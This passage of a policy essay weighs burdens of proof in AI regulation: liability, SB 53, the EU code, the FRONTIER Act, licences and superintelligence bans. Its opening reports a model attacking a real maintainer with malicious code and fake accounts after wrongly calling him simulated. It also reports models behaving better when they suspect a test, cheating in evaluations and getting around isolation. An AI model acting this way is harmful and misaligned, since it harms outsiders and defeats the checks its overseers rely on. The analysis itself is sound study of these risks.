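The second incident happened at AISI itself, during tests of models' hacking abilities. The models had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off, conditions that AISI's *Incident Report* describes as deliberately permissive. AISI's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, counts 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

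Mythos 5 had described the maintainer in its reasoning as a simulated character. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident offline. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise to the model's summary of its earlier work. As they added more, the model more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked every time they let it continue with its task. Even when they explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

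Järviniemi and colleagues say Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and so allowed the attack to continue. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also use.

They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

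| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
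| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. If practical obstacles stopped GPT-5.5 from attacking, a more capable model with the same disposition might attack.

Such incidents can also look extremely rare, depending on which records are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found four cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems, and no others as serious. That is fewer than one in 100 million, but the search covered all sorts of work, much of which gave a model no opportunity to attack anyone. All four cases came from hacking tests in which the models had internet access by mistake. The figure reflects how often serious incidents turned up in a huge and mostly unrelated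 collection of records, so it does not measure the same thing as the nine runs in 43, which show how a model behaves in a permissive hacking test.

### When a model suspects a test

The newer Anthropic models in the table look much better than Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues do not conclude that the newer models are safer, because those models also raised the possibility that they were being tested far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of its runs. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

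Suppose a dangerous model would attack in 30 percent of the runs it believes are real and never when it suspects a test, while a safe model never attacks. If the dangerous model never suspects a test, its chance of completing 20 runs without attacking is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand, so 20 clean runs would be excellent evidence of safety. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of runs, it attacks in only 3 percent of all runs, and its chance of 20 clean runs is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent. The clean record then has a Bayes factor of 0.54, which only about halves the odds that the model is dangerous. If the model always recognises the test, a clean record doesn't change those odds.

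This problem affects other reassuring results. In AISI's tests of whether models would undermine research on AI safety, some newer models refused to help far less often than earlier ones. AISI said it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they were aware of the evaluation.

Suspicion can also make a result look worse than it should, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack in the belief that nobody can get hurt. In 89 percent of the simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the correct statement that the results it was receiving were fabricated. Its 32 percent figure may therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence. In July, Mythos 5 had also described its target as simulated when the target was a real person.

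The two errors don't cancel out. If a model produces an alarming result while suspecting a test, it has still exceeded its instructions, since the attacks were outside its task even in a simulation. A reassuring result may show only that the model behaves well when it thinks someone is checking. An agency that relied on such tests would have reason to give alarming results more weight than reassuring ones, even if it weren't trying to be cautious.

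### From an attack to a catastrophe

These findings strengthen Tokson's first two steps. AI systems are now better than most people at some dangerous work, and several have pursued an assigned goal by means their operators had ruled out. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so the Hugging Face attack was an extreme case of a common behavior.

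The last step, from misbehaviour to mass death, is still supported mostly by argument. Both groups of investigators think the agents were mainly trying to complete their tasks or get a good score. Nobody died, and the agents' runs came to an end. An agent that attacks a website to pass a test might attack a hospital's network for an equally trivial reason, but researchers have not observed this. Slow detection is a worrying sign about whether people could step in. The agents in AISI's tests began their unsanctioned activity on 25 July and the institute's security team noticed it on 28 July, which is a long delay when an attacker can get through a guarded network in five hours.

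How much this should change the counsel's estimate depends on what he expected. He had earlier estimated the risk at 1 in 10,000, giving the nine specialists a 1 percent chance of being right. To reach the licensing rule's threshold of 1 in 500 for a disaster that kills 10 million people, he would have to raise that chance to 20 percent, which would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 25.

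The July incidents are probably not very strong evidence of catastrophic risk. Many people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe would still have expected an agent with its safeguards off to cheat in a hacking test. If these doubters would have put the chance of such an incident by now at 50%, and the nine specialists would have put it at 100%, the Bayes factor is only 2, which raises the counsel's probability to about 1 in 5,000. The evidence would be much stronger against a doubter who had said that AI agents would never cooperate to attack an outsider.

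The incidents may matter more because they are proved facts than because they change the odds of catastrophe. Lord Nicholls required a forecast of harm to rest on proved facts, and before July 2026 the nine specialists might have struggled to name one about loss of control. They can now point to hundreds of agents that got around the isolation their operators intended and attacked another company. They would still have to connect those attacks to the system the agency is being asked to license, and to millions of deaths.

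## Who has to prove what in AI rules

The law determines whether the nine specialists have to make that connection or the company has to rule it out. If nobody can do either, and the agency has read every test and still cannot tell whether the system is safe, some rules would leave the system on sale and others would keep it off the market. Rules on AI allocate the burden of proof in four main ways.

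| Arrangement | Who must show something | What they must show | If the evidence settles nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | The victims | That the system caused their loss and, usually, that the company was careless | The company pays nothing |
| Disclosure | The company | How it looks for danger and what it found | The system stays on sale |
| Power to block | The government | That the system is dangerous enough to stop | The system stays on sale |
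| Licence | The company | That the system is safe enough to release | The system stays off the market |

The head of licensing wants the last arrangement, while the counsel could live with any of the other three.

### Liability after harm

AI companies already face lawsuits under the common law, the judge-made rules applied in the barge case. Ball's (2025) *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute, would reinforce those rules and add transparency duties. It would also create a three-year "learning period" to prevent "a patchwork of precautionary AI regulations".

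Liability lets a company release what it likes and makes it pay for its mistakes, which works well if it can pay. If a life is worth $10 million, a disaster that kills 10 million people costs $100 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most 1 percent of that. If it cares only about its own money, it will take a precaution only when the chance of disaster is at least 100 times the level that would justify the precaution for society. The victims would also have to trace the plague or cyberattack to one company's model. Liability therefore gives companies the weakest incentive to prevent the disasters that worry the nine specialists most.

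### From SB 1047 to disclosure

California first tried a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Tokson supported. The 2024 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year, and assess before release whether the model could cause mass deaths or $500 million of damage. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Each company would have made the assessment itself, and the state's attorney general would have had to prove a violation in court, so the bill was not a licensing law.

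Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used for something risky. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do. He therefore did not require full proof of danger, but he wanted more evidence than the bill's supporters had offered. His point about size is fair, since training cost is only a rough guide to danger, but a law that also covered small models would have burdened many more developers.

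A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to report serious incidents to the state. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company must disclose how it deals with that risk, but it does not have to show that the risk is below any particular level.

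Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, criticize SB 53 for keeping the earlier bill's claims about catastrophic risk while dropping the means of checking them. They list outside safety determinations, the shutdown requirement and civil penalties among the provisions dropped. SB 53 does in fact allow civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but they are right that no outsider has to confirm what a company reports.

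New York's RAISE Act changed in the same way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to bring it close to California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident.

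The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is legally weaker than either statute because its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later.

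### What the European code says about precaution

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market or society. A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the code does not bind companies or courts, but it and the European Commission's guidelines are the most authoritative reading of the law short of a court ruling.

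The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, endorses the precautionary principle by name, "particularly" where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. The only consequence it draws from the principle is that companies should take account of current trends in AI development and adoption when they identify risks. For example, if models are quickly getting better at virology, a company should put engineered plagues on its list of risks before any model can help make one. The chapter does not require companies to stop whenever they are uncertain.

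The chapter also uses the phrase "conclusively ruled out", which applies to a company's choice of methods, though it sounds like a demand for proof of safety. Signatories will often have to use the best available methods for assessing and reducing risk, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. For example, a company whose model plainly cannot write working software would not need the most elaborate hacking tests.

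The rule on release is less demanding. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are "acceptable". The company writes the criteria itself, usually as levels of capability, and must add a safety margin in case its tests missed something or people get round its safeguards. Before release, it must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company must therefore give reasons for its decision, but it does not need the office's approval.

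The Act itself lets the Commission restrict or recall a model, and demand new safeguards if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A concern can be substantiated even if no one has shown that the harm is likely, so this standard suits the head of licensing better than the counsel. The Commission could not enforce these duties with fines until August 2026.

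### Who can stop a model in America

In June 2026 the US government blocked two AI models without relying on any AI safety law. According to Anthropic, quoted in Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, officials ordered it to suspend all foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees' access. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export controls. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* points out that an executive order issued shortly before had disclaimed mandatory licensing of new models. In effect, Anthropic now needed a licence, but there was no published standard for getting one.

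Two proposals would replace this improvised power with a defined one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Anthropic circulated its own draft privately until Politico published it on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft sets the same minimum harm as California's law: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act sets the same minimum, but the two proposals differ in who has to convince whom.

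| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| What the government must show | "Adequate evidence" of a present or impending catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk |
| How far judges defer to officials | They overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | They decide every question afresh |
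| Outside evaluators | Need a licence from the Commerce Department | Only have to register with it |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without first warning the company if the danger is too close to allow it. The order lasts up to 45 days. A longer order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it, which requires a new finding each time. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the Secretary must withdraw an order once the risk has passed.

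Short orders can reasonably rest on weak evidence. If a year's delay leads to 20,000 deaths, a 45-day delay leads to about 2,500. If the order would certainly prevent a disaster that would kill 10 million people, the action threshold is 0.025 percent. But the bill does not define "adequate evidence", and the official who issued the order, or that official's appointee, conducts the hearing on it. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims.

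Anthropic's draft protects companies from that kind of haste, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks it protects them too much. Under the draft, the court must consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from not blocking it.

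The earlier formula for courts, F/(F + M), shows why this matters. F is the harm from blocking a safe model, and M is the harm from allowing a dangerous one. A judge who leaves out M would have to be 100 percent certain that a model is dangerous before blocking it, and no evidence can provide that certainty. Judges are unlikely to ignore the millions of deaths described in the petition, but the draft gives a company's lawyers a reason to argue that the court should give those deaths no separate weight.

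Anthropic called its draft bill "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft put some of the company's published ideas into legislative language and left out others it still hoped to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company circulates a bill because it wants that bill. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had said in June it was time to go "beyond transparency" to binding regulation. Cimino has promised to rewrite the provisions that override state laws.

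After what happened in June, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge to review the Commerce Department's actions. But an AI agent can get through a guarded network in five hours, and a court that hears evidence on every question may take weeks. A short-term order, reviewed by a judge within days, would address both problems better than either text. The FRONTIER Act would also stop officials from using other laws to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, though they might avoid this rule by giving a different reason.

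The FRONTIER Act would also apply outside emergencies, requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given "the probability and magnitude" of both. This test is close to the action threshold, so the more people a model might kill, the smaller the chance of disaster a verifier can accept. Severity can therefore lower the standard of proof for danger under the bill, at least in a verifier's assessment. For emergency orders, the bill sets a single minimum, so a risk to 51 people meets the definition as fully as a risk to everyone.

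Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards fixed by law, because verifiers can change their methods as AI changes. Anthropic's draft does not provide for such licences. Charlie Bullock expects that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

Neither text is law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before the newly elected members take their seats in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

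### Licences

No American or European law requires developers of general-purpose models to prove, before releasing a model, that it will not cause a catastrophe. China's rules come closer in form. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public, but the assessment largely concerns the content a service might generate.

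A US Senate bill of 2025 would go part of the way toward making developers prove that their models are safe. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would ban the release of an advanced model, including one with published weights, unless the developer took part in a federal testing programme. Breaking the ban would cost at least $1 million a day. The developer would have to submit to the tests, which is easier than proving that the model is safe.

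The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, went further in 2024 with a model bill that would have required permits for the most powerful systems. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz quotes Will Duffield of the Cato Institute calling it an unconstitutional "system of prior restraint". American courts are very reluctant to let officials decide in advance what people may publish. The objection is stronger against a licence to publish research or model weights than against a licence to sell a service, since companies already need the government's permission to sell drugs or flights.

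### When a company cannot rule danger out

AI companies have sometimes put the burden of proving safety on themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. Its policy called for these safeguards if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. In one trial, people planned how to obtain a biological weapon, and those using the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The company decided that it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, and described the step as precautionary and provisional. The safeguards included filters for requests about weapons and better protection against theft of the model.

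OpenAI did much the same in July 2025, when it treated its new ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026 it made a statement about "Critical" cyber capability, the top level of its scale. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development. In December the UK's AISI said its tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both.

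To see how such a trigger shifts the burden, suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of being able to help novices make a weapon. A test for this ability catches 80 percent of the models that have it and wrongly flags 10 percent of those that do not.

| Test result | Chance that the model is dangerous | Safeguards if danger must be more likely than not | Safeguards unless danger is below 1 percent |
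|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 47% | No | Yes |
| Clean | 2.4% | No | Yes |

The result of this test doesn't change what a company does under either rule. A company that waits for proof of danger never adds the safeguards, and a company that has to rule danger out always does. The second company has an incentive to build a better test. If the test caught more than about 92 percent of dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms, the company could skip the extra safeguards for a model that passed. The first company has no such incentive, because a better test could only add to its costs.

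A low standard of proof suits these triggers because the measures they set off are fairly mild. The companies still released their models, and the filters mainly hurt scientists whose legitimate questions they blocked. A rule that stopped a release whenever danger could not be ruled out would be far more burdensome and need a better justification.

The obvious weakness is that the company runs the tests, decides what they mean and can change the policy. About a week before it announced the safeguards for Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders who might steal the model. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Each of these may be defensible, but a company gains from an early release and would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. It therefore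 has a reason to interpret ambiguous test results as ruling the danger out.

The safeguards for Opus 4 are some evidence that companies don't always give in to this pressure. They don't show how often companies do give in, because a company can decide its model is harmless without announcing it. SB 53 helps a little by requiring companies to follow the frameworks they publish and banning false statements about catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would help more, though the company would choose and pay them. Having the government assign them would be better still.

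### The case against precaution in AI law

In November 2020 the White House budget office told federal agencies to avoid a precautionary approach that held AI to an "impossibly high standard", because society would lose the benefits and America might lose its lead. It asked agencies to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace. This argument works well for self-driving cars. Human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year on American roads. If automated cars would halve that number, a regulator that delayed them for a year while looking for proof that they never crash would let about 20,000 people die.

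The guidance does not support ignoring catastrophes, though. It told agencies to consider the size of a possible harm as well as its likelihood, and counted a risk as unacceptable if its expected costs exceeded its expected benefits. The head of licensing could cite that part of the guidance to defend her rule.

Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, argued in 2019 that governments should follow an "innovation principle" instead of the precautionary principle. They reasoned that the great majority of innovations do more good than harm, so the government should leave a new one alone unless there is specific evidence against it. That is a sensible starting assumption when nothing else is known about an innovation. It is much less useful for judging models that have already attacked strangers' computers, because those attacks are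 specific evidence of the models' risks.

Adam Thierer, another advocate of light regulation, has long argued that people who base policy on worst-case scenarios will never get the best cases. He would let companies experiment without permission and correct problems as they arise. People did learn to use cars and electricity this way, though with many accidents. The method works only if people can survive their mistakes and reverse them, and nobody can promise that for an engineered plague. For most uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or writing advertisements, Thierer's approach need not conflict with the agency's, because the agency's rule covers only systems that might kill millions.

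Critics of precaution also warn that strict rules will move AI development to China or elsewhere. A rule that only moves the danger abroad removes just a small fraction of it, which raises the threshold C/(eL). This objection concerns how well a rule would work, and the rule's supporters have to answer it with evidence. The objection is weaker against safeguards that protect people wherever the danger comes from. It doesn't apply to a requirement to report test results to the government, unless the requirement is so burdensome that companies leave to avoid it.

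In late 2025 the White House prepared an order to override state AI laws. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes the leaked text, which called SB 53 "premised on the purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. If the law cost companies a total of $100 million a year, an invented figure, it would have to reduce the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 10 percentage points to be worth the cost, which is implausible. But it would have to reduce the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people by only one in a million. A suspicion may therefore be enough to justify making a company publish a safety plan, though it would not justify closing the company.

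As critics rightly argue, requiring a licence amounts to a ban if nobody can meet the standard for one. Supporters of licensing often overlook this.

### Can anyone prove a model safe?

Proving that a model is dangerous can be easy, since breaking into a guarded network once shows that it is able to. Proving that it lacks an ability is harder, because the testers may not have tried the right instructions or tools. Proving that it will never misuse an ability is harder still.

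Proving that a model is safe is difficult partly because of the number of tests required. If a model has passed n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it fails less than once in a thousand tasks, they need about 3,000 tests without a failure, and to show that it fails less than once in a million, they need about 3 million. Companies can run millions of automated tests, so they could meet even the one-in-a-million standard for simple tasks. But the result holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

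Seth and Sankarapu argue that no amount of testing could establish some of what governments now want to know. For example, a regulator may ask whether a model has a hidden objective that it pursues only when nobody is watching. A model that conceals such an objective during every test produces the same record as a model that never had one. Even if a claim is true, they call the assurance behind it "fragile" when an outsider cannot check that assurance under similar conditions, or when the evidence does not support the claim.

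They accept that watching what a model does is often enough to show bias, to measure how reliable it is at a defined task, or to show that it has a dangerous ability. They object to relying on it to show that something, such as deception, is absent. They reviewed 21 laws, frameworks and other instruments and studied seven more closely, including SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. Outside evaluators did not routinely have all the access they would need to check the claims covered by any of the seven.

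One remedy is to look inside the model. A *linear probe* is a simple statistical tool that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity, such as one that appears when the model is being deceptive. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. If such a probe did not flag a response, the odds that the response was deceptive would fall by a factor of about 20 to 100.

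Those figures come from experiments in which researchers already knew which responses were deceptive. A new model might represent deception differently, and nobody would have a list of its real lies to check the probe against. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would also mean wrongly flagging about 100 of every 10,000 honest responses. Seth and Sankarapu themselves think such methods are not mature enough to fill the gap alone. They recommend that laws limit the weight given to behavioural tests, and that companies let outside evaluators examine their models' internal workings before release.

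A company can also try to show that its precautions are adequate even if the model is not trustworthy. It might keep the model on isolated computers, have people approve its important actions, and hire testers to look for ways around these controls. Engineers can test these precautions without having to answer the unanswerable question of what the model's objectives are. But OpenAI's agents got around such isolation in July 2026, and a company whose safety argument depends on containment has to retest it whenever the model becomes better at escaping.

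Under the European code, a company can instead show that its model is at least about as safe as one it has already assessed. Comparing two models is much easier than proving either one safe, and it suits a small update to an existing system. It would be a poor basis for approving a long series of models if each were compared only with the last. If every comparison allowed the risk to grow by 10 percent, the risk would be nearly seven times as high after twenty models.

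The agency's licensing rule requires a company to show that its system "will not cause mass death". If the rule were taken literally, no company could meet it in December 2026, and the head of licensing would be enforcing a ban that she had not asked the legislature to approve. She could write a standard that a company might meet, such as requiring that outside evaluators judge the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people to be below 0.2 percent. The company would not choose the evaluators, and they would have access to the model's internal workings and the controls around it. The counsel would ask how they arrived at the number, as he asked the nine specialists, but this time the company would have to answer.

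## Calls to prohibit superintelligence

Supporters of prohibition think that no company could yet meet any sensible licensing standard for *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms people at every kind of mental work, and that governments should stop anyone from building it. This is the hardest test for the lower-proof view, because the alleged harm could hardly be greater and the remedy would bind every country. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

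1. Superintelligent AI could end humanity.
2. Nobody can show that it would not.
3. A prohibition would lower the risk.
4. The cost of a prohibition is acceptable.
5. Therefore governments should prohibit superintelligence now.

The argument as it stands doesn't support its conclusion. A lighter measure might lower the risk almost as much while giving up far less, and supporters must separately justify acting now. If the first premise means only that extinction can't be ruled out, Manson's objection applies, because a prohibition might end humanity too. Supporters therefore need some reason to think that the probability of extinction from superintelligence isn't tiny.

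### Who wants a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, published a Statement on Superintelligence. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text, a single sentence calling for a ban that governments would not lift until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developing superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed, including Prince Harry and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

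In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who founded the campaign group ControlAI, calls on governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. An earlier essay, *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025), compares the task to saving the ozone layer. That comparison makes a ban look easier than it would be, because when governments agreed to protect the ozone layer, scientists had already measured the hole and chemical companies could develop substitutes for the gases. Lawmakers in America and Britain have proposed bans, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

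The main proposals at the United Nations in September 2026 were milder. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal led by Finland and Norway, mentions AI systems that had got around safeguards during testing. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing and perhaps an international oversight body.

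Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, describes the rest of that week. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wanted governments to halt work on AI that improves itself and to make companies guarantee safety before developing a system. Two months later, a UN summit in Barbados ended with a general message that AI should be human-centred and well governed, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

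### Whether international law already requires action

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the precautionary principle and the right to life already give states a legal duty to regulate AI that might cause extinction.

They first have to show that the precautionary principle applies outside environmental law. They point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and to trade rules on food safety. But they also cite the World Trade Organization (WTO) panel on genetically modified crops, which noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. They also cite the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who thought in 2007 that general international law limited the principle to the environment. In 2011 an international tribunal on the law of the sea saw "a trend" towards making precaution part of customary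 law, which suggests that the process was unfinished.

Druzin and colleagues must then show that the precautionary principle requires states to act, not just that it permits them to. The same tribunal held that states sponsoring seabed mining must respond to "plausible indications of potential risks". This supports their argument, though the case concerned one industry under a particular treaty. In a 2010 dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues concede that such a reversal lacks enough international support, yet they also say that states should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the possible harms, a standard few medicines would meet.

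The legal authorities do more to permit government action than to require it. In an asbestos case, for example, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority of qualified and respected scientists. By analogy, the nine specialists could help a government defend a restriction but would not oblige it to adopt one.

The right to life binds states rather than companies, but a state must also protect people from dangerous private activities. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person's life. Druzin and colleagues prefer the UN Human Rights Committee's broader wording, "reasonably foreseeable threats". They note that in *Billy v. Australia* (2022) the committee considered a danger from rising seas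 that was ten to fifteen years away. But the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could argue that it also has time to protect people from superintelligence, although supporters of a ban would disagree.

Even if every step in Druzin and colleagues' argument holds, states must regulate but may choose how. The paper leaves the form of regulation open, so a testing or licensing law might be enough. Its best precedent, *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), supports a duty to investigate. The European Court of Human Rights found against Romania because the country had not seriously assessed an industrial risk or informed the public about it.

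### Whether superintelligence could end humanity

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, has drafted a treaty to ban superintelligence. Its staff think that developers are not on track to make it safe, but in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue from a more widely shared view: many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, and nobody would accept such odds from a nuclear plant. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of extinction at about 50 percent. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) also expects those answers to come too late, which would explain why nobody can yet settle the second premise.

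Narayanan and Kapoor reject the first premise. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people still in control. They describe this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. But someone can agree that AI will most likely stay under control and still see a 5 percent chance that it kills everyone. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely even if it does not share their goals.

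Lind objects that there is no "one" AI to regulate. He sees it as a tool with separate uses in fields such as medicine and commerce, where existing laws mostly suffice. He quotes Lina Khan, a former head of America's Federal Trade Commission, who says that prosecutors can already charge companies and their chiefs for releasing dangerous products. This argument seems right for a system that reads X-rays. Supporters of a ban could answer that they want to forbid general ability, and that nobody could prosecute a company after human extinction.

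### Whether a ban would hold

Miotti wants to ban systems that can outsmart and overpower people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*. Nobody can be sure a system has that ability until someone has built it, so a ban needs limits that inspectors can check in advance.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored building.

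These limits apply to far more than superintelligence. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, took about four and five times as much computing, respectively, as the upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the upper limit low because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous system. People could keep using existing models and still build narrow ones, such as those for self-driving cars.

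A fixed limit also weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations would achieve what had first taken 10²⁴. If each of the 16 chips averages 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of 10²⁴ would take them about four years, but after four years of better methods they could match the result in about 18 days. The treaty therefore also restricts research on AI methods, though Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

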